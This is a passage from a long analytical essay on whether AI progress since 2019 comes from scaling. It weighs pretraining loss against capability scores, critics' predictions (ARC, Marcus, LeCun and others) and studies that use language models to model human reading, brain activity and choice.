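| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

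The index combines results from many benchmarks. It uses item response theory, a statistical method that jointly estimates how hard each test is and how able each model is, so researchers can compare models that took different tests. According to *Epoch AI*, a reference page on the organisation, Anthropic's version relies mostly on internal benchmarks, and its scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones. But Epoch AI's public scores for o1 and o3 are 142.7 and 147.1, so the comparison between those two doesn't depend much on Anthropic's private tests.

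GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by up to 22 points. They may share a base model or have very similar ones, in which case nearly all of the difference comes from what OpenAI did after pretraining and from the reasoning that o1 and o3 write out. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four and scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o, but it had no reasoning training and scored lower than both o1 and o3.

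Anthropic's models follow the same pattern. 机器之心 reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5, although their losses were nearly identical. An unreleased model from August 2026 had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 (0.238 against 0.243) but a slightly lower score (175.8 against 177.4).

Pachocki's thesis is compatible with these cases. If post-training harnesses what pretraining produced, then perhaps o3 is better than GPT-4o because OpenAI had learned to get more out of much the same predictor. OpenAI says that written reasoning doesn't lower a model's perplexity, as overfeed.news reports, so nobody should expect the loss to reflect it. But this defence could explain any gain. A testable claim would be that each level of loss limits what post-training can achieve. To test it, someone would have to take models with the same loss and train them with reinforcement learning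 until they stopped improving. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 only show that the limit at a loss of about 0.90, if there is one, is no lower than 149.

Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to measure how much models improve without any change in loss. He fitted a linear regression to data on 19 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to about a trillion parameters. The regression predicts a model's ECI score from its release date and its base model's loss, with the loss adjusted for differences between tokenizers.

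The formula fitted the scores well. At a fixed loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so the score at a fixed loss rose about 52% as fast as theirs (interval 35% to 75%). Measuring loss on web text, on code, or on a mixture of other material gave much the same result.

Both halves mix scale with other improvements. The half that goes with release date reflects whatever improved over those 18 months besides the loss, including larger amounts of reinforcement learning, which also used compute. The half that goes with lower loss includes better data and designs as well as larger training runs. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models, but it does show that Kaplan's examples weren't isolated cases.

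The timing of the gains also suggests that reasoning mattered a lot. Epoch AI reports that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The timing matches only roughly, since Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration to April 2024, slightly before those models came out. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, one of four measures showed no acceleration.

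In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist looks at each company's scores separately. OpenAI's best scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. nostalgebraist thinks Anthropic's speed-up came later because large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning reached the company later, and finds this simpler than some people's explanation, which is that coding agents were helping Anthropic's researchers. No one explained OpenAI's speed-up that way, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. The reinforcement learning explanation is plausible, but it rests on two changes of slope in sparse data.

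### Why did loss start falling faster in 2026?

OpenAI's pretraining barely improved for most of the period from 2023 to late 2025, with GPT-4.5 the main exception. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, released almost three years earlier, and concludes that OpenAI's progress in this period came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. Many critics expected scaling to stall during these years.

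Cotra and Denain, researchers at the evaluation organisation METR, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures and found that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio is between about 4 and 10 depending on the fitting method, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

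One explanation, given in *gw's Shortform* (2026), is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and caught up. Its president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then apply the methods from that research in a few successively bigger runs, using the much larger amount of compute it had accumulated.

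The figures fit the catch-up explanation quite well. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, loss fell by about 0.15, an average of 0.04 a year. A company improving steadily at that rate would have reached the same loss. If the explanation is right, the steep part of the curve partly reflects progress that was delayed during the flat part, and OpenAI's loss should soon fall more slowly again. If it keeps falling at 0.156 a year after the backlog of research and compute has run out, the explanation will look much weaker.

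Anthropic's curve also seems to have steepened in 2026, though less clearly, which gives some further support. By a rough calculation from the published points, its loss fell by about 0.02 a year up to April 2026 and 0.04 a year after that. Techkoll reports METR's view that part of the difference between the companies may come from OpenAI's flat years, since Anthropic's loss had kept falling.

The break could also be partly an artefact of measurement, as Mowshowitz reports the philosopher Toby Ord suspects. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small. Ord has also objected that recent models train more on code, so a test on code exaggerates their improvement. Ivanov's results weaken this objection, because they changed little with his choice of text, but they come from open models.

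OpenAI also changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it isn't clear whether the chart corrects for this. If the new tokenizer cut the same code into 5% fewer tokens, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would be equivalent to about 0.86 on GPT-4's tokens, which would make it clearly better than GPT-4 instead of about equal. An error like this would make progress in the flat years look slower than it was, and the ratio of 7.1 would be too high. It couldn't explain the steep fall in loss in 2026 unless OpenAI changed something else in the measurement then.

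More puzzlingly, the capability indices show no matching break. If better prediction makes a model more capable, scores should also have accelerated in early 2026. Techkoll reports a possible explanation that three METR researchers proposed on 5 December. Models differ in how well they predict each token and in how much they gain from writing more tokens before they answer. Benchmarks usually let a model write a lot, so its score can rise because it makes better use of those tokens, even if its base model's loss stays the same. OpenAI's progress may have come mostly from better use of tokens in 2024 and 2025 and more from better prediction in 2026, while overall capability kept rising at a similar rate.

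METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note that had less review than its reports. But it would explain both GPT-4o and o1, and it fits the evidence collected in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), where a base model's loss was strongly correlated with what the finished model could do without writing out any reasoning.

It's hard even to convert the fall in loss into effective compute, because the lowest possible loss is unknown. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) notes that Pachocki concedes this. The step from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra removed 47% of the reducible loss if the lowest possible loss on OpenAI's code is 0.6, but only 24% if it is 0.3. At the rate implied by the refitted Chinchilla formula, the improvement would have taken about 35 times as much effective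 compute in the first case and about 4.5 times as much in the second. That formula describes different text and older models, so neither number is an estimate of what OpenAI did.

### Which meaning of scale holds up

More compute with a fixed recipe predictably lowers the loss, but it can't explain most of the progress since 2019. The best evidence is that most of the 2026 Claude models stayed below 10²⁶ FLOP, which Grok-3 had already passed in early 2025. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Anthropic has clarified that the figure includes post-training, so the company hasn't just moved the compute to a later stage. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, may still have exceeded that threshold, because the statement covers only most of the releases.

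According to 机器之心, Kaplan goes further. He thinks better algorithms have dominated recent gains, and that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP on a single training run. But he also thinks compute is perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need a great deal of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. If so, a company with more compute finds better methods faster, and compute helped produce some of what researchers count as algorithmic progress.

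For pretraining, the evidence best supports the looser meaning of "scale alone", which includes methods that help only at scale. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute, and a lot of work on model design made larger runs possible. But even here scale doesn't explain all of the gain, because selecting better text made small models many times more efficient, and that improvement didn't depend on a large run.

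Pretraining alone can't explain the gap between GPT-4o and o3. Scale explains it only in the broadest sense, which counts reinforcement learning and long answers as inputs. That is reasonable, since both use a lot of compute, but researchers first had to find a way to train models so that writing more tokens led to better answers. Giving GPT-4o a hundred times as many tokens would not have turned it into o3. The broad claim that AI improved because its inputs grew is therefore true, but that growth alone doesn't account for the improvement.

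## What did critics of scaling predict, and how have their predictions fared?

For almost forty years, critics have argued that neural networks lack something people have, and that making them bigger won't supply it. Several were plainly wrong about what the systems would be able to do. Some of the same critics were right that pretraining bigger networks on more text would need additions, such as the reasoning training that separates o3 from GPT-4o. A few of their claims, mainly about how much data a system needs and whether it can keep learning while in use, haven't been tested fairly.

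### Recombining familiar parts

In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn published *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* in the same issue of *Cognition* as Pinker and Prince's critique of the past-tense network. They pointed out that anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John", and called this property of thought systematicity. If the mind builds thoughts by putting symbols into roles, anyone with one of these abilities will also have the other. But someone could just as easily build a network that handles one sentence and not the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that networks either can't explain systematicity or have it only because they implement a system of symbols, in which case the explanation is the symbol system and not the network.

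One testable part of this is whether a trained network can reliably recombine familiar parts. In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested it with SCAN, a set of about 20,000 artificial commands paired with the actions that carry them out. "Walk left twice", for example, means turn left, walk, turn left, walk. After training on a random 80% of the commands, a recurrent network got 99.8% of the others right. In a harder test, the training data included thousands of commands such as "walk twice" and "run twice", but "jump" appeared only by itself. The networks then had to carry out commands such as "jump twice", and the best network got 1.2% of them right.

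Lake and Baroni largely solved this problem themselves in 2023. They trained a transformer on many small puzzles in which the meanings of the words changed from puzzle to puzzle, so it could do well only by working out the meanings from a few examples and recombining them. On a test with invented words, people got about 81% right and the network did about as well. It also got more than 99% right on the "jump" test, but it failed when commands required longer sequences of actions than any in its training.

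A pretrained language model can handle the long sequences too. Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google showed in 2022 that a model from the GPT-3 family got at least 99% right on SCAN, including the longest commands, when the prompt contained 14 examples and told the model to break each command into simpler ones first. With ordinary step-by-step prompting, it got 16%.

The prediction that networks can't generalise in this way was wrong. Fodor and Pylyshyn's defenders can still argue that plain training wasn't enough, since one of these networks was trained to recombine parts and the other needed help from its prompt. They can also argue that a network which recombines parts reliably has probably implemented symbols. Test scores can't settle whether it has, just as they couldn't settle the dispute over past tenses.

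### Causal models and few examples

Lake, Tomer Ullman, Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman argued more broadly in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017) that people learn quickly because they build models of what causes what, starting from basic ideas about objects and other minds. One of their examples was Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between ice floes. A DeepMind network played it for 924 hours and a professional gamer for two, yet the network scored less than a tenth as much. Later versions reached 96% of the gamer's score but needed just as much practice. A person could also switch straight away to a new goal, such as getting the lowest possible score, while the network would have to train again.

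EfficientZero, a 2021 program, beat the average human score across a set of Atari games after two hours of play on each, although it did much worse than people at Frostbite. It learned a model of each game and used it to plan, roughly as Lake and colleagues had recommended, but it had no built-in concepts of objects or minds. Language models can take on a new goal as soon as someone describes it.

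The claim about learning from little data is harder to judge. A language model can pick up a new task from three examples in a prompt, but only after pretraining on far more text than any person encounters. Children probably hear fewer than 100 million words by their early teens, while Chinchilla trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, over 10,000 times as many. Critics are right that today's systems learn inefficiently by this standard. We don't yet know whether a general network could manage with as little data as a child gets, and companies that already have the extra data have little reason to investigate.

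### The ARC tests

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, proposed in 2019 that intelligence is how efficiently a system learns new skills, because a developer with enough data can get a system to score highly on any known task. In his test, ARC, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. Each puzzle uses a different rule, so memorising old ones doesn't help much. In 2024 he argued that scaling up language models would not solve ARC.

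Chollet was right about the plain scaling recipe. GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC-AGI in 2020, and after four years of scaling, GPT-4o scored only about 5%. In December 2024, a preview of o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more compute. Chollet accepted this as a real advance in adapting to new tasks. He and his colleagues at the ARC Prize Foundation had a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, ready by the next spring.

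Programs have now beaten that version too. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the best score in the foundation's contest, where programs must run offline on limited hardware, rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026.

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of small games with no instructions. Players must work out the controls and the goal by experiment, and their score depends on how many actions they take compared with people who are also new to the game. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 both scored below 1%, and the foundation studied 160 of their runs to find out why, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. When GPT-5.6 scored 7.8% in July, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called the figure scandalous for a model so good at everything else.

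The scores then rose very quickly:

| Model | Standard test program | Program that keeps the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch, March 2026 | 0.51% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | 7.78% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

The first two rows come from Zeng, Wang and colleagues' *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, the third from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the others from Faisal.

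The two columns differ because of the harness, the software that passes information between the model and the game. With the standard harness, a model can keep only the notes it chooses to write. The other kind also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that this change, together with a way of condensing long histories, tripled GPT-5.6's score. More elaborate software can raise scores further. NVIDIA (2026) raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100% by building an agent system around it. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened, and plan with it. This method scored about 99% on the public games.

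Most of the credit for Astra's 99.9% has to go to the model. The harness is an addition to the plain recipe, as a critic could point out, but preserving a model's own reasoning gives it no knowledge of the games. With that harness, Astra took fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to keep separating people from AI, but says that Astra has matched and surpassed people on it.

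Astra's notes are also relevant to the argument about causal models. It invented a compact shorthand for where objects were, how they affected each other and which moves to make next. Lake and colleagues seem to have been right that causal models matter for learning quickly, but they were too pessimistic if they thought researchers would have to build in the starting ideas by hand.

ARC Prize (2025) had said after the previous year's contest that AI still needed new ideas to reach human-level generality, and the foundation doesn't think Astra has reached it either. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. The foundation's next test, planned for early 2027, is meant to require new ideas. Critics can fairly complain that no score could prove the foundation wrong, because it designs each test around what AI still can't do. But it said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that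 a perfect score would not prove general intelligence, so it hasn't changed its position after the fact.

### Systems still built on ideas about the mind

A few researchers still build systems on theories of human thought, often because they want systems that learn from less data. Weitekamp and MacLellan (2026), in *SMTB*, describe a program that finds analogies by matching relations. Given that water flows from a beaker to a vial because the pressure is greater in the beaker, and that heat flows from coffee to an ice cube, the program matches pressure to temperature and can infer that the difference in temperature causes the heat to flow. It has to avoid matching water to coffee just because both are liquids.

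This program is a component for simulated students that learn school procedures from tutoring software. The simulated students often need 12 or fewer practice problems and no pretrained language model. Weitekamp and MacLellan say this is many orders of magnitude faster than reinforcement learning. The comparison somewhat favors the simulated students, because they receive each problem already encoded as symbols, while a network that starts from pixels or raw text must also learn how to represent the problem.

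*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes a solver for ARC-AGI-2 that uses no neural network. It searches for short programs that reproduce the examples. It scored 13.33% on the public puzzles at $0.000035 per puzzle, and anyone can read its reasoning. Combined with the best neural solver of 2025, it scored 31.53% in the contest, above the 2025 winner's 24% but far below the 91.25% that won in 2026. Case and Danger think a mixture of neural and symbolic methods would do better than either alone, and they don't want the field to return to purely symbolic AI.

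Neural networks can also learn from much less data than language models use. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch for an hour and a half on about a thousand puzzles, with no other text or images. It solved 44% of the original ARC test but only 7% of ARC-AGI-2. According to Faisal, another small model trained from scratch, with 76 million parameters, reached 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2. The need for large amounts of data therefore isn't entirely a property of neural networks, although no one has produced a general assistant from only a thousand examples.

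### Marcus's wall

The psychologist Gary Marcus argued in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (March 2022) that scaling laws were only observed patterns that might stop holding, and that the measures that improved with scale didn't capture real comprehension. He wanted hybrid systems that combine neural networks with symbol manipulation.

His forecast of what the systems would do failed quickly. GPT-4 came out a year later and was much better than its predecessors at almost everything, and there have been several improvements of that size since. Marcus has a better case about how to build the systems. In 2025 he wrote that o3 and Grok 4 had vindicated him, because they did better when they could write and run code, which is a way of manipulating symbols.

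I would say he is half right, if that phrase weren't so convenient for everyone.

The models benefit from symbolic tools, but they write the programs themselves, without the hand-written knowledge that symbolic AI depended on. Astra also scored 99.9% without running code, since ARC Prize let it run code only in a separate test.

Marcus has also made predictions that are easier to score. In 2022 he offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet that AI would not manage three out of five tasks by 2029. One was to work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, and another was to turn mathematicians' written proofs into a form that a computer can check. After the mathematical results of 2026, the cooking task probably favours Marcus more than the proof task does.

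### A survey and a return to research

Many researchers shared Marcus's doubts. In a survey published in March 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% of 475 respondents, most of them academics, thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. This prediction is hard to judge because researchers don't agree on what would count as general intelligence, and "current approaches" in early 2025 could mean pretraining alone or include the new reasoning models.

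Ilya Sutskever is a harder critic for supporters of scaling to dismiss, because he helped to create AlexNet and co-founded OpenAI. In November 2025 he told Patel that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling, and that the field was now returning to an age of research, only with big computers. He worried that models generalise much worse than people, though he didn't expect progress to stall. He compared models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins contests, but who will probably have a less impressive career than a talented student who practises for 100 hours.

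OpenAI's training loss began to fall faster within months of Sutskever's interview, so pretraining could still improve models more than many people who quoted him supposed. But OpenAI's president credited two years of research for the model it released around then, which is roughly what Sutskever would have expected. It is still unclear whether his claim about generalisation is right.

### LeCun and world models

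Yann LeCun, who built the convolutional network that AlexNet resembled, has made some of the boldest predictions. In January 2022 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that pushing a table also moves an object sitting on it, because no text explains this. Chatbots were answering such questions correctly by the following year.

He also had a mathematical argument. If each token a model writes has a one in a thousand chance of taking the answer irretrievably off course, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 37% chance of being correct, and one of 10,000 tokens has a chance of about 1 in 22,000. The arithmetic is correct, but the assumption that models can't recover from mistakes is wrong, at least for models that have been through reinforcement learning. Reasoning models do better when they write more because they can notice a bad step, go back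 and try something else.

In his third argument, LeCun compares the data a child sees with the text used to train a large language model. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and he estimates that the optic nerves carry 20 million bytes a second. The total is about 10¹⁵ bytes, some 50 times as much as the text. He concludes that AI should learn mainly from video and similar data, and should predict an abstract summary of what comes next instead of every pixel. The result would be a world model, which a system can use to work out the consequences of an action before taking it.

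Counting bytes exaggerates the difference, since most of what a child sees is nearly the same as what she saw a moment earlier. But learning from video has had some success. In 2025 LeCun's group at Meta trained a model on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of robot recordings, and it could plan simple movements for robot arms in laboratories that weren't in its training data. LeCun was wrong about what text can teach, but nobody has yet scaled his alternative as far as language models, so there's no fair comparison between them.

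### Diminishing returns

Sara Hooker argued in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025) that adding compute to pretraining no longer reliably improves performance. She pointed to small models that beat much larger ones. For example, Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms the older BLOOM, which has 176 billion.

Comparisons like this show that methods and data improved between the two models, but they don't rule out that a larger Aya would have been better. Still, Hooker was right that size is a poor guide to ability, and the many strong Claude models trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP are further evidence of this.

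Returns to scale always diminish under a power law, so the practical question is whether progress slows. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises a study of Anthropic by METR, which estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR observed no strong diminishing returns. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of this.

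Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, argues that maintaining the pace of AI progress takes exponentially more resources. He estimates that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. This is compatible with METR's finding, since companies can progress faster each year while using more resources for each step.

### Answers that a computer can check

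METR's other large study of November 2026 measured time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In METR's original results, time horizons doubled every four months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added tasks that would take people far longer. Growth on tasks with checkable answers was still exponential, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This growth is hard to reconcile with any prediction that progress would stall.

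The results in mathematics are even more striking. OpenAI mentions in its post on the ARC games that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, an old problem about networks of points and lines. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers. Critics who believed that these systems only recombine their training text have to explain how recombination could contribute to proofs that nobody had found.

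In *「超知能」近づく？*, Gebru and Bender responded to the summer's announcements by arguing that the mathematical results were less novel than they seemed and that companies were exaggerating. Their article came before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and their arguments are much less convincing when applied to that proof.

But these results are limited evidence about progress in other fields, because programs can check answers in mathematics and programming, which lets developers use reinforcement learning on a huge scale. Epoch AI notes that the acceleration it found in AI progress is concentrated in these two fields and may not extend to work that is harder to check.

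METR also tested models on work of that sort. It asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving, though. On the design task, METR rated the models of a year earlier "clearly below the bar" and newer ones such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". Critics are right that models' judgement currently lags behind their coding, but a year of such progress gives little support to the prediction that it always will.

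### Who moved the claim?

Supporters of scaling often accuse critics of moving the goalposts, and the history of ARC shows why. But supporters have also changed what they mean by scaling. Around the time of GPT-3, the bold claim was that pretraining larger networks on more data would be enough. By January 2025, Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, was describing three scaling laws: one for pretraining, one for post-training, and one for the compute a model uses while answering. On a definition this broad, almost any improvement that uses a lot of compute counts as a success for scaling. Marcus's side also defines success too broadly if it counts every model that runs a program as a success for symbols.

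Pretraining needed substantial additions, so the original claim was wrong on that point. Most of those additions were further training of general networks rather than theories of how people think, so the critics' usual alternative was wrong too.

### Learning on the job

Sutskever and Sutton both doubt that a model with fixed parameters can learn from its work as an employee does. The ARC games are some evidence against this view, because Astra learned unfamiliar rules in a single session by taking notes and retaining its earlier reasoning. But a game lasts a few hundred moves, while most jobs take months to learn.

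OpenAI has reported that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign than on METR's original tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared company data with estimates of METR's time horizon for the same models, meaning the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. The estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as the one Google found. Some of that gap may be due to the estimates, which are extrapolated from other benchmark scores. The rest could be because models fail to learn what a colleague would know after a few months, or because real tasks are vaguer and harder to mark. Someone could separate these explanations by giving a model and a new employee the same job for half a year and comparing how much each improved.

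## Do scaled models still explain human thinking?

Newell and Simon wrote programs to explain how people think. The companies behind today's language models did not have that aim, but psychologists use the models to study people because the models predict a good deal of what people do. The dispute over whether a good prediction explains anything is much older than these models.

### Chomsky and Norvig

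At an MIT symposium in 2011, Steven Pinker, who had criticised the past-tense network in 1988, asked the linguist Noam Chomsky about the success of statistical models of language. Chomsky answered that researchers in this area had a notion of success that was new in the history of science, one that "interprets success as approximating unanalyzed data". He has made the same point about physics, arguing that a big computer with enough videotape of the view from a window might predict what will happen outside better than any physicist could, without anyone learning any physics.

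In *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*, Norvig, then Google's director of research, agreed that engineering success isn't the measure of science, but thought it was evidence that a model gets something right. He also tested one of Chomsky's most famous examples. In 1957 Chomsky had pointed out that "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical and the same words in reverse order are not, although no English speaker had encountered either. Norvig trained a crude statistical model on books published before 1955, and it calculated that the grammatical version was about 10,000 times more probable.

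He conceded more on insight. Using a trillion words of English, he found that the spelling rule "I before E" is right 79% of the time. Adding "except after C" lowers this to 75%, because of words like "science" and "ancient". A large table of letter sequences would do much better than either rule, but people wouldn't learn from it how spelling works. Understanding that takes a model that includes sounds, syllables and the languages that words came from.

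His other example was the US Supreme Court, where every justice shakes hands with every other. The formula n × (n − 1)/2 gives the number of handshakes among n justices, and a table of the answers for zero to nine justices is just as accurate for courts of those sizes. But if Congress added a tenth justice, only the formula would give the answer, which is 45.

This shows that an explanation lets us work out what happens when circumstances change. Language models fall between the formula and the table. They handle many new cases, as a formula does, but nobody can read them as one. Norvig suggested studying such models from the outside, by looking at where they succeed and fail and how this depends on their training data. Researchers have since done this with reading times.

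### Reading times

People tend to read a word more slowly if it is hard to predict. Psycholinguists measure this with surprisal:

surprisal = −log₂ P(word | the words before it)

Loss is the average surprisal over a text, so any language model already provides surprisals. To test whether they help predict reading times, researchers first predict those times from simple features such as word length and position in the sentence, then add surprisal and measure how much the predictions improve.

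Several studies between 2018 and 2021 found that language models with lower loss also predicted people's reading times better. At the time, it seemed that the better a model predicted text, the better it modelled human readers.

Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, found the opposite in larger models. They tested 17 transformers from three families, with 124 million to 66 billion parameters, against the reading times of 181 people reading stories and the eye movements of 10 people reading newspaper editorials. In every family, the smallest model fitted the human data best, and the fit got steadily worse with size.

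The large models' errors were mainly on nouns, adjectives and names, where people slowed down more than the models' surprisals implied. For example, a small model might give a surname in a news story a probability of 1/1,024, or 10 bits of surprisal, while a large one trained on many mentions of the name might give it 1/4, or 2 bits. If each bit adds 4 milliseconds of reading time, the predicted delays are 40 and 8 milliseconds. A reader who has never heard of this person might pause for 35 milliseconds, which is closer to the small model's prediction even though the large model is better at predicting the text.

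Training data seems to be the main cause. *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (Oh, 2023) found that most transformers of present-day size fit human reading times best after about two billion training tokens, and fit them less well with further training. Chinchilla was trained on 700 times as many tokens. Past the two-billion mark, training made the models better at predicting words but worse as models of human readers, much as a calculator subtracts better than a child without showing how the child does it.

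Large models may still contain predictions that are closer to a reader's expectations than their final output is. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (2025), Kuribayashi and colleagues extracted next-word predictions from the middle layers of large models instead of the last one. These predictions fitted human data as well as those of small models, or better. But with dozens of layers to choose from, a researcher could find one that fits by chance, so the result needs testing with the layer chosen in advance.

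### Brain recordings

Antonello, Vaidya and Huth (2023) found in *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI* that larger language models predicted brain activity better. They used recordings of three people listening to stories in a scanner that tracks blood flow in the brain. They fed the same stories to language models and saved the models' internal activity at each word. For each small patch of brain, they fitted a weighted sum of these activity values to the recorded signal, then tested it on a story they had held back. The correlation between predicted and actual signals rose with the logarithm of model size, and was about 15% higher for models with 30 billion parameters than for those with 125 million.

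The difference from reading times is probably due partly to the method. Surprisal is a single number, so it becomes a poor predictor if a model has been trained on too much text. Brain comparisons use a weighted sum of thousands of a model's internal numbers, and the weights can filter out whatever people don't share with the model. Larger models also provide more numbers to choose from. *From Language to Cognition* (AlKhamissi et al., 2025) controlled for this larger set of numbers and found that model size no longer reliably predicted how well a model matched the brain. The match also followed a model's grammatical ability more closely than its knowledge of the world, which continued to improve later in training.

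This isn't settled. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Nick Oh and Gobet, 2026; not the Oh of the reading-time studies) cites 2025 work by Gao and colleagues in which the match kept improving with size. In that study, models trained to follow instructions did no better than pretrained models of the same size.

### Centaur

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes Centaur, the most ambitious attempt to turn a language model into a model of people. The researchers started with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. They collected 160 psychological experiments, in which 60,092 people had made 10.7 million choices, and rewrote every session as English text to form a dataset called Psych-101. A typical line records which slot machine a participant chose and how many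 points they won.

The researchers kept Llama's own parameters fixed and trained only a small correction added to each layer. A layer with 8,192 inputs and 8,192 outputs has about 67 million weights. The correction reduces the inputs to 8 numbers and expands these back to 8,192, which takes only 131,072 weights. The loss counted only the tokens that recorded a person's choice, so Centaur learned to predict what people did and not the wording of the instructions. Training took about five days on one chip.

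The researchers trained on 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested on the rest. They also tried experiments that Psych-101 didn't include:

| Test | Centaur's loss | Llama's loss | Cognitive model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| A treasure hunt with magic carpets instead of spaceships | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| A gambling task with three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
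| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | |

A loss of 0.44 means that Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64% to what the person chose, compared with 57% for the cognitive models. It beat them in all but one of the experiments where the researchers compared them. Like the people in the original study, Centaur predicted players' moves in simple games well when the players were human and badly when they were artificial.

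The comparison is a bit unfair to the cognitive models. Psychologists usually fit these models to each person separately, but here each model used one set of parameters for everyone. In the three-option task, the cognitive model also had to use parameters from a task with two options.

Binz and colleagues then tested whether Centaur's internal activity had become more like the brain's. Centaur's activity predicted the brain scans of 94 people playing the treasure game better than Llama's did. For scans of people reading short sentences, its advantage was barely distinguishable from zero.

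### More data on more people

The group has since built a larger collection, Psych-201, with data from 208,021 participants. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, used it to compare pretrained models with the assistants that developers made from them. In almost every pair, the assistant predicted people worse. Pretrained Qwen models predicted people better with each generation, but the loss from post-training grew about eightfold between Qwen2 and Qwen3.5. This loss was largest for reasoning and language tasks, which makes sense because reinforcement learning rewards correct answers and people often give wrong ones.

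Centaur was also trained after pretraining, but on human choices, and it predicted people's behavior in new Psych-201 tasks better than its base model did. So the effect of post-training depends on its objective, and companies have chosen one that suits customers.

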